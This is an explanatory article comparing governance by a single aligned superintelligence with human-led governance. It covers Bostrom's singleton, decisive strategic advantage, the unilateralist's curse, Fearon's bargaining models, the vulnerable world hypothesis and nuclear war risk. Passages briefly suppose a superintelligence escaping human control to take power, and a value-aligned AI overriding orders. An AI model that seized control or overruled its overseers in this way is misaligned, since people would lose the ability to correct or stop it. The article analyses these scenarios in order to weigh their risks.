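# Would a single aligned superintelligence reduce catastrophic risks compared with human-led governance?

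## The two ways of governing being compared

A single aligned superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is far more capable than any human, acts for good ends, and has so much power that no state, company or other AI can overrule it. Under human-led governance, people and their institutions make the final decisions, with or without AI tools. Supporters of a single superintelligence think it could end the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which persist while many fallible governments and individuals hold dangerous powers. Critics reply that everything would then depend on one design or one group of controllers, and that the attempt to create such a system could itself start a war.

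Nobody has seen an aligned superintelligence govern, so claims about it rest on argument, expert forecasts and, to a small extent, experiments with much weaker systems. Human-led governance has a record of actual events, many of them bad. The comparison is therefore uneven, because it sets a hypothetical system against institutions whose failures are well known.

### Superintelligence, alignment and decisive advantage

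A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A superintelligence might exceed us by as much as we exceed frogs or field mice. The transition from general intelligence to superintelligence could be fast, because AI systems already help to write the software for their successors, and each generation might speed up work on the next (an "intelligence explosion"). Sceptics answer that procurement and production would still slow down even brilliant ideas. The speed matters here because a fast transition could leave one project far ahead of the rest, while a slow one would give rivals time to catch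 up.

No superintelligence exists as of late 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted further acceleration in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not.

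An AI is aligned when its aims match those of a specified party or standard. An obedient AI does what a particular person or body wants, whereas an AI with value alignment acts on good values of its own and may refuse an order that conflicts with them. Early writing did not separate these two kinds of alignment. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, used the word "Friendliness" for behaviour that a human would view as benevolent, and described a Friendly AI as one that does what you ask so long as it hurts nobody else. He also allowed for a "failure of Friendliness", in which an otherwise Friendly AI does harm because its goals contain an error or because it misunderstands the world. An aligned AI that governed could therefore still cause a disaster by acting on false beliefs.

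To rule, the AI or its owners would need a decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. This advantage is relative to what others have, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination is also much harder than destruction. Russia and the United States, for example, can devastate each other but can't govern each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder of such an advantage could make it permanent by using it to stop every other AI programme by force.

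Analysts disagree about whether any lead in AI would be large enough to give a state a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that a superintelligence could neutralise an adversary's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or building a leak-proof missile defence. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that others think espionage would soon erase the lead. All these views rest on argument rather than evidence. A state that gained a decisive advantage could, in Rendall and colleagues' terms, turn international relations from anarchy (no common government) into hierarchy, and a superintelligence that escaped human control might take the top of that hierarchy itself.

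### Bostrom's singleton

The general concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It must also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

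The definition doesn't specify who rules or how well. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts cases without a ruler in the ordinary sense, such as a moral code that spread until everyone enforced it on everyone else, provided it was prescriptive enough to coordinate action across the whole of society. A singleton could contain many different people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only guarantee security or a few other background conditions, and be almost undetectable in daily life.

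All these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but the result is bad for all. Bostrom's leading example is the arms race, which is expensive even if no war follows. He also lists a scramble for resources in space, one state or elite seizing a decisive technology and using it to harm everyone else, and evolutionary pressure towards outcomes nobody would choose. A singleton is thus both a cure for a dangerous monopoly of power and a possible result of one. Bostrom answers that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly.

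The same note contains the main objection. If one state goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, pass on their technology or serve as a model for its reformers, but nothing outside a singleton could do any of this if it went bad. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this risk by preserving different societies within itself, but this only works if the singleton is good to begin with. He also thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. The result would be lock-in, meaning that nobody inside the system could change its rulers, rules or values.

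Bostrom considers it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. As historical evidence, he cites the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. This growth is weak evidence that the units will eventually merge into one, and it doesn't show whether a single unit would be safe.

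### From world government to a ruling machine

Long before computers, people hoped that a supreme authority could end war, and others feared such an authority. In 1795, Immanuel Kant favored a league of republics because he expected a world government to become a tyranny. Support for world government was strongest after the atomic bombing of Japan in 1945. Albert Einstein called for one in a 1947 open letter to the United Nations General Assembly, and by 1950 the world federalist movement claimed about 156,000 members in 22 countries.

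Politics defeated the proposal for a world government. Sumner Welles, a former American diplomat, doubted in 1946 that Moscow would join one on any terms but its own, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, saw the proposal as a route to world domination. The Baruch Plan, an American plan from the same year to put atomic energy under international control, also failed. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes that failure to Stalin's recognition that the Western side could easily outvote him. Drawing on Bostrom, the article then argues that many of the factors that restrain people from pressing a decisive advantage, such as reluctance to gamble everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, need not restrain a machine. On this argument, the fact that the bomb did not produce a singleton in American hands is poor evidence about what a superintelligence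 would do.

Around 2001, proposals for a supreme authority began to give that role to a machine. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger's recollection, describes Yudkowsky proposing a global "Sysop" to an audience of five. This superintelligence would have absolute control and act as humanity's system operator, enforcing safety and preventing rogue AIs. The details rest on one man's memory after more than twenty years, which is weak evidence. Bostrom published his first informal remarks on the singleton in 2002. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", only mildly smarter than humans but with powers of surveillance, to hold off more dangerous technologies until people understood them better. Yudkowsky has since changed his position and now urges a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

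### Four roles for one AI

These proposals give the machine very different jobs. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises the types of AI the book distinguishes. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues objectives on its own, which may be long-range. "Sovereign" here means autonomous, so an AI that worked unsupervised in an office would be one even if it ruled nobody. Comparing governments also requires asking who can overrule whom, which gives four roles.

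| Role | Who takes the final decision | Is it a single ruling AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign ruler | The AI, on its own values | Yes |
| Instrument | The governing body that commands it | No, the governing body rules |
| Minimal enforcer | The AI on a few prohibitions, people on everything else | Yes, within those prohibitions |
| Adviser | People, who may reject its advice | No |

The minimal enforcer would police only a few matters, such as the building of nuclear weapons, but it counts as governance by a superintelligence because nobody could overrule it on those matters. If a parliament could switch it off, it would be a tool of human-led governance.

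If a state or council used an unrivalled superintelligence as its instrument, it would form a singleton, but the ruler would be human. This still counts as governance by a single aligned superintelligence here, because no rival could overrule the AI and because obedient alignment would produce this arrangement if one party won the race to build superintelligence. Its dangers lie more in the people who give the orders. An AI that only advises belongs to human-led governance, however clever it is.

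*Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) uses a similar division. Dewey finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of danger from rapidly improving AI: international coordination, a sovereign AI, a human project empowered by AI, and some other decisive technological advantage. Of these, only the sovereign AI takes the final decision away from people.

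In practice the roles may be hard to keep separate. *Superintelligence 15* notes that each type of AI could more or less emulate the others, and that the difference between a genie and a sovereign is small. An adviser would also be close to a ruler, though without the legal authority, if nobody could check its advice or dared to refuse it. An AI that must wait for human consent may fall behind one that need not. Letting people preview the AI's plans would help only in part, because an AI that misunderstands what people value, and does not know where it is wrong, cannot point to the detail they would reject.

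### Human-led governance as it stands

The world today has no singleton. Sovereign states recognise no common government, and the United Nations, with 193 members, mostly advises them and helps them cooperate. International law works largely by consent. A state may decline to join a treaty, interpret it in its own favour or break it, though it may then face disapproval, sanctions or, in some cases, force. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had no army and depended on great powers that were reluctant to act. Members could also leave, as Germany did. The United Nations Security Council can make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

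Individual nations control the most destructive weapons. Several have given assurances that humans will keep control of nuclear launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Human-led governance therefore means that human institutions have the authority to make important decisions and to take them back from machines, even if a human does not make every one.

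Human-led governance could take the form of a single world government as well as many independent states. A democratic world republic, for example, would be both human-led and a singleton. Human-led governance can also change, so a fair comparison sets the single AI against both the present human arrangements and the best ones people could realistically build.

### Two questions that are often confused

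One question is whether catastrophic risk would be lower under a superintelligence that is assumed to be aligned than under human-led governance. Another is whether anyone should try to create such an AI, given that alignment may fail. People who answer yes to the first question often write as if they had also settled the second.

A little arithmetic separates them. Let *H* be the risk of catastrophe over some period under human-led governance, *A* the risk under an aligned AI and *M* the risk under a misaligned one. Let *q* be the chance that alignment fails, and *T* the transition risk, the one-off chance that the attempt itself ends in catastrophe. The stipulated question is whether *A* < *H*. The practical question is whether

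*T* + (1 − *T*) × [(1 − *q*) × *A* + *q* × *M*] < *H*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent under human-led governance (*H*), 2 per cent under an aligned AI (*A*) and 100 per cent under a misaligned one. If the chance that alignment fails (*q*) is 25 per cent, attempting to build an aligned AI carries a 26.5 per cent risk even with no transition risk, which is worse than leaving people in charge. The attempt reduces the risk only if *q* is below about 18 per cent. A transition risk of 5 per cent lowers that limit to about 14 per cent.

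If "aligned" means "will not cause a catastrophe", the definition supplies most of the answer. Anyone claiming that an aligned superintelligence would reduce risk therefore has to define alignment by the AI's aims or its obedience, and then show that lower risk follows. Assuming alignment also leaves open whether to hand over power. In *AI #197*, a newsletter of December 2026, Mowshowitz opposes giving the future to AI even if it is aligned, though he concedes that strong forces would push for a handover and that the known alternatives look even worse once a superintelligence exists. He also sees no reason to think that anyone could align one.

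### What counts as a catastrophe

Estimates of risk depend on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Three thresholds recur in estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI: 100,000 deaths, 10 million deaths, and the death of 10 per cent of humanity, which today would be just over 800 million people. The Second World War meets the first two thresholds but not the third, because it killed over 60 million people, about 3 per cent of the world's population at the time.

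Figures for different thresholds cannot be added. If forecasters give a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills at least 10 million people and a 4 per cent chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity, the total is still 10 per cent, because the first figure already includes the larger wars. Adding the chance of a nuclear war above one threshold to the chance of a pandemic above another gives a sum that measures no definite event. Even when the thresholds and periods match, addition double-counts the cases in which both disasters happen. Two independent risks of 10 per cent give a 19 per cent chance of at least one disaster, not 20 per cent.

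## Why many independent powers can cause disasters none of them wants

The case for a single supreme authority mostly doesn't depend on AI. Separate powers can cause a catastrophe they would all rather avoid, because risks add up across many actors, armed rivals fail to reach bargains that would benefit both, and competition rewards dangerous behaviour. These claims rest on logic and simple models. Historical cases illustrate them, but nobody has measured how much risk each mechanism adds.

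### When one actor is enough

Suppose that each of *n* actors could cause a disaster alone, and that each does so over some period with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a catastrophic war in a given decade (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 per cent. Over a century at the same rate, it would be about 60 per cent, even though each state would be very unlikely to start such a war in any one decade.

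The total risk rises much faster if a dangerous technology spreads from states to individuals. If a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had one chance in a million of doing so, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63 per cent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a population of 8 billion, this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would number more than 8,000 people.

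The formula assumes that powers act independently, but real powers respond to one another. Fear of retaliation lowers every state's *p*, while a shared crisis can raise them all at once. The number of actors, *n*, is also uncertain and can be larger than the number of governments. Bostrom cites the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who claimed that for much of the Cold War Washington had delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command. A single authority reduces *n* to one only if nobody inside it can act alone. Even then, it lowers the risk only if its own chance of causing the disaster is below the combined risk from the separate powers, which is 8.6 per cent in the nuclear example.

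### The unilateralist's curse

Agents who act independently can cause harm even when they all mean well. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes several agents who care only about the common good, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each follows her own judgement, the group takes the step more often than it should, because their estimates differ and the one who acts is the most optimistic, who is also the most likely to have overlooked the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because she valued the item more highly than everyone else did.

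Suppose nine laboratories have made the same discovery, publishing it would do net harm, and each laboratory has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes is 79 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for a lone laboratory. One party did override the rest in the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published hydrogen-bomb secrets despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's writer believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny.

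The published version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes that agents in this position should defer to the group. The evidence for that advice is thin, and the paper concedes that history doesn't clearly support it, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out. Another critique, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, denies that the curse affects every agent in this position, because an agent who knows that she may be wrong, and that others face the same choice, can hold back accordingly.

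In the laboratory example, a majority vote would prevent more mistakes than a single ruler no wiser than any one laboratory. The nine laboratories voting together would publish less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas the single ruler would publish 16 per cent of the time. A superintelligence would have to be far more accurate than a single laboratory to beat the vote. The voting rules also matter. If five members each hold a veto, and each has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging a beneficial proposal, they will block it 58 per cent of the time.

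### Why bargaining fails

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should be better for both. Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) examines why states sometimes fail to find one. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both. That range is 20 wide, equal to the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

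Private information can still lead to war. Suppose A may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of victory to 0.8. A strong A would expect 70 from war and reject anything less, while a weak A would settle for 50. B doesn't know which it faces. If B offers 70, it avoids war and keeps 30. If B offers 50, it keeps 50 if A is weak, but if A is strong, there is a war from which B expects only 10. If B thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that A is strong, offering 50 gives B an average of 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40. That is more than the 30 it would keep by offering 70, so B makes the low offer and accepts a one-in-four risk of war. A can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement to gain another 20. Proving the claim might mean revealing the weapon, and B could then prepare against it.

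Two sides can go to war even when both know everything, because nobody can enforce their promises. Suppose that A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, which yields its value only from next year on, and that each side loses 10 if they fight. A's chance of victory will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year. A could then expect 80 from war, so B would get at most 20 in a settlement, whereas B can expect 30 by fighting now. A would promise B 35 to keep the peace, and B would accept if it believed the promise, but A will have no reason to honour it once it is stronger. B therefore attacks. The same reasoning is behind the fear of preventive war against a state that is pulling ahead in AI.

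Fearon also considers whether states go to war over things they can't divide, but he finds this explanation less convincing because one side can usually compensate the other. His model treats each state as one person who suffers all the state's losses from a war. But a leader who expects glory from victory and little personal loss from defeat has less reason to settle.

### Arms races and the vulnerable world

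In an arms race, each side is safer if it arms, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up poorer and no safer than if neither had. Bostrom puts American spending on nuclear weapons during the Cold War at 9.3 trillion dollars in 2018 prices, though he allows that these weapons may have saved money on conventional forces. Rivalry also makes states careless. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, give the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. Bostrom sees a similar pressure in a race to superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

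Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from such cases. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

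The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns. States also have no dependable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have many different motives, including self-interest and, in a few cases, a wish to destroy. Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could be fatal under these conditions.

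| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | A nuclear bomb that anyone can build from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed | Global governance |
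| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage for private gain | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance |
| 0 | Well-meaning users overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | Caution and study, which help only in part |

Type 1 risk depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, a single success would be catastrophic. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be killers would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a new weapon might let one person kill a million people or a billion, and at the upper end even a few remaining killers could cause a catastrophe. Type 2b disasters require no malice.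 Bostrom suggests that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half of humanity to adopt a practice whose combined effects were ruinous.

The two general remedies, preventive policing and global governance, are drastic. Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and alerts human officers to suspicious activity. He calculates that the system would cost 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would forbid states to use the dangerous technology and inspect them as intrusively as necessary. Some threats require both remedies, since one state that refused to police its laboratories could expose everyone to a pandemic. Policing without global governance might make war worse, because the bloodiest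 wars between states have relied on governments that could tax and conscript efficiently.

Neither remedy has to involve a superintelligence. Bostrom says that, under his hypothesis, a superpower able to impose a rescue plan on everyone else would be enough. He also doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning, because negotiations and surveillance systems take years to complete, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He leaves open whether the remedies would be worth their dangers and whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

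### What a single authority removes, and what it moves inside

Under a singleton, there are by definition no sovereign equals to fight wars or run arms races against each other. The authority could also enforce the promise that A could not make credible to B. A world government too weak to enforce such promises would not be a singleton.

Under a single power, other conflicts become internal. The highest office becomes the most valuable position in the world, so factions have more reason to fight over it, and no outside court can make the winners keep their promises to the losers. The ruler's promises to its subjects are equally hard to enforce. Central control of weapons doesn't prevent a coup either. During the August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. The unilateralist's curse can still arise among generals, engineers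 or heads of agencies if any of them can act without the others.

A regime could also turn on its own people. Bostrom notes that rulers today have reason to avoid mass killing because it provokes revolt and wrecks the economy. He says an AI police force and robot workers might remove those restraints, but would probably also weaken rulers' motive for killing, since they could hold power without it and give everyone a high standard of living.

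Type 0 dangers remain no matter who holds power. Bostrom defines them as cases in which even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with a dangerous action because they wrongly believe its benefits outweigh its harms. Being the only authority gives a ruler no special insight into physics or biology. A superintelligence might be intelligent enough to spot the hidden danger, but an equally intelligent AI that only advised human governments could give the same warning. Type 1 dangers also remain unless the authority monitors individuals.

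Weaker arrangements might remove some of the same risks between states. Jebari and Adler use "world system of governance" for anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a world state with a monopoly of force. They argue that any of these would make great-power war less likely, ease security competition and reduce free-riding, such as the hoarding of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes one version, in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use weapons of mass destruction. He thinks this is safer than gathering the weapons in a single state.

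The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that political unity would help enough. He argues that the United States already has reason to protect its own citizens, who make up 4.2 per cent of humanity, so a world state's incentive to prevent extinction would be only about 20 times as strong. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit comes from ending the rivalry, which a comparison of incentives leaves out. Their reply is sound for war and arms races, but they admit that it is hard to predict how much the risk would fall.

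### Doubts about the hypothesis and its remedies

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the paper on the unilateralist's curse, who looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do and found none. Sandberg noted that assault rifles and nuclear weapons can kill a similar number of people per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. A reader of Hanson's post objected that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build.

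A flat trend is reassuring about gradual change but is weak evidence about sudden discoveries. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and the first chemist to make oxygen and a strong spark might burn the whole surface. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, so the planet is only an illustration of how a simple danger could stay hidden until science advanced.

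Nielsen contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its destruction near-inevitable, even without stronger government. He sees a range of positions between the two. He also sees no ordinary way to test either hypothesis, since both concern all possible future technologies, and this counts against treating either as established. Hanson adds a warning based on the legal saying "bad cases make bad law". Extreme but unlikely scenarios can favour less government as well as more, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other.

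A strong government can also cause such disasters. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson compares a government to a person who would die in any month in which his mood turned suicidal. To have an even chance of living 83 years, or about 1,000 months, he would need a monthly risk below about 0.07 per cent. When one of many competing powers destroys itself, others take its place and resources, but a world government has no successor. Readers replied that constitutions guard against passing moods, since a new mood has to last about four years to win a majority in Congress. They also said that American and Russian arsenals already threaten everyone.

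Whether Hanson is right depends on how far one power's failure spreads. Take nine independent powers again, each with a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself. If the damage stays within each power's borders, civilisation ends only if all nine fail, and the chance of that is 0.01⁹, or one in a billion billion. If any one failure ruins everybody, the chance is 8.6 per cent. With a single world power that has the same 1 per cent chance of failure, the risk is 1 per cent in both cases. Merging the nine therefore greatly increases the risk if disasters stay contained but reduces it if they spread globally, provided that the new power is no more likely to fail than each of the old ones.

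That proviso is open to attack. Bostrom himself calls a world government a possible "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it could lock itself in. Hanson once took comfort in thinking that existing forms of government would be too incompetent to last long on a world scale. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries instead about a highly competent one with bad goals. He is thinking of "futarchy", his proposal to let betting markets choose the policies that best serve agreed goals, but the worry applies more strongly to a superintelligence because its competence would not be in doubt.

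Defenders of strong government answer that having no government can be worse. A speaker in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that even Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than living without any government does, and gives Somalia as the example. This is a fair point against having no state, but most people who reject a world government already live under a national one.

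The remaining objection is that better defences could make central control unnecessary. One commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an EA Forum essay, argues that very good vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system would be enough against an engineered disease without mass surveillance. Another replies that Bostrom analyses surveillance rather than prescribing it for everything, and would agree that many solutions are possible. Bostrom does favour speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

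Nielsen wants that approach to be compatible with a liberal society, and notes that markets supply too little safety because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. He recoils from Bostrom's surveillance scheme, citing the Stasi and the KGB, but asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees of liberty and the power to stop catastrophes, though he offers no design himself. Bostrom argues that better defences fail wherever attack keeps a lasting advantage. Vaccines and clean air can reduce the harm from a pathogen, but he suspects that no technology may ever protect cities from nuclear explosions.

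## Nuclear war: what a single AI would change

If Bostrom is right that no technology may ever protect cities from nuclear explosions, safety depends on nobody setting the weapons off. A single aligned superintelligence could disarm every state and prevent any from rearming, or it could leave the arsenals in place and improve the decisions people make about them. An AI that only advised governments could also improve those decisions, so better judgement is a weak reason for wanting a single ruling AI. Disarmament is a stronger reason, because states that fear each other have never agreed to give up all their nuclear weapons. There is historical evidence of these human weaknesses, but only theoretical arguments that an AI could remedy them.

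### False alarms

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. A government that fears losing its own missiles on the ground has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites' sensors had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flares. Petrov had no power to launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

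A superintelligence might have recognised the sunlight at once. But better warning may reduce the risk of a mistaken war by less than it reduces false alarms, because leaders act more readily on a system they trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system gives one false alarm a year and leaders have a 1 per cent chance of launching in response to each. The risk of a mistaken war is then about 1 per cent a year. An AI that cut false alarms to one a century would reduce this to 0.01 per cent if leaders stayed as sceptical as before. If they came to act on half of its alarms, the risk would be 0.5 per cent a year, half of what it was with the old system.

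Removing the deadline for deciding whether to launch would help more. Leaders need to launch on warning only if waiting could leave them unable to retaliate, and a single AI that had dismantled every missile would end that fear. States can get part of this benefit without an AI by storing warheads apart from missiles, or by relying on submarines that would survive a first strike.

### Misjudged escalation

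In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers argued over whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or blockade it. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) cites a history of the crisis in which the hawks favoured whatever seemed most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves favoured whatever carried the least risk of nuclear war. Both camps were estimating that risk without knowing that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

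Governments today would have similar gaps in their knowledge. In 2024, Kwong and colleagues held three workshops, with 36 experts in all, on imaginary crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from one threshold to the next, starting with 100 more deaths and ending with a nuclear attack on an American state. They thought a country might put its nuclear forces on alert to frighten an enemy, protect the weapons, impress its own public or practise. An opponent who misread the reason might escalate in response.

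A superintelligence with access to both sides' plans could tell them the real reason. It could also solve Fearon's problem of private information by confirming that a secret weapon existed without revealing how it worked. But both sides would have to believe it, and neither would believe an AI that belonged to the other. A shared AI, or one that ruled both, would be more credible, but a government that doubted the AI's impartiality could still fight as long as it had its weapons.

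### Deliberate first use

A leader may also order a nuclear strike with full knowledge of the facts. The American president has sole authority to order the use of the country's nuclear weapons, so the decision depends partly on one person's character. In autumn 2022, American intelligence estimated a 50 per cent chance that President Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson, according to the journalist Bob Woodward (cited by Kwong and colleagues). Russia withdrew the troops, so the estimate was never tested. Participants in the workshop on China thought that a Chinese defeat in a war over Taiwan would be especially dangerous because it could threaten the regime's survival.

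Better information does little to prevent a nuclear strike by a leader who understands the danger and accepts it. To prevent such a strike, someone must be able to block the order, or the weapons must no longer exist. A single AI that controlled the world's arsenals could block the order, but it would have sole launch authority. If it obeyed one person, that person would face even fewer checks than an American president does, because no human officer could refuse to pass on the command.

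Leaders may also strike first out of fear. Suppose a country expects to lose 100 if its rival strikes first, 80 if it strikes first itself and suffers retaliation, and nothing if neither side attacks. Striking first then makes sense only if it thinks the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to attack. If a new technology let it destroy most of the rival's missiles, and so lose only 20 by striking first, it would have reason to do so if it thought the chance of attack was above 20 per cent. The rival could make the same calculation and become more afraid in turn.

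Universal disarmament would end the fear of a first strike, but the abilities needed to achieve it could first make that fear worse. For example, disarmament would require finding submarines, which today can hide and retaliate after an attack. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American arms-control officials, covers the possibility that AI will make submarines easy to detect. A ruling AI could use this ability to make sure no state had hidden weapons, but a single state could use it to threaten a first strike.

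### Unauthorised use

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain, who had no contact with Moscow, wanted to fire the torpedo, and a senior officer named Vasili Arkhipov talked him out of it. These accounts rest largely on crew members' conflicting memories.

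Electronic locks and rules that require two people to act together already make unauthorised launches harder. Replacing the whole chain of command with an AI would remove officers who might launch without orders, but also those who might refuse a disastrous order. A value-aligned AI might refuse such an order, but an obedient one would not. Disarmament avoids this trade-off, since a mutineer or thief would have to build a weapon before using it.

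### Spread to new states

Each new nuclear power adds another government that could make any of these mistakes. For *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2025. Of these, 85 per cent expected at least one more country or territory to get nuclear weapons within ten years. Among that group, 66 per cent named Iran, 53 per cent Saudi Arabia and 47 per cent South Korea. About 30 per cent named Turkey and 24 per cent Germany, both of which the United States now protects.

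Many states want nuclear weapons because they fear a neighbour or doubt that an ally would defend them. A single AI could remove both reasons by guaranteeing every state's security, and it could inspect them all to check that none secretly kept or built weapons. States can disarm without such an authority, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six nuclear weapons and later let international inspectors examine the programme's records. But South Africa wanted to disarm and had few weapons to account for.

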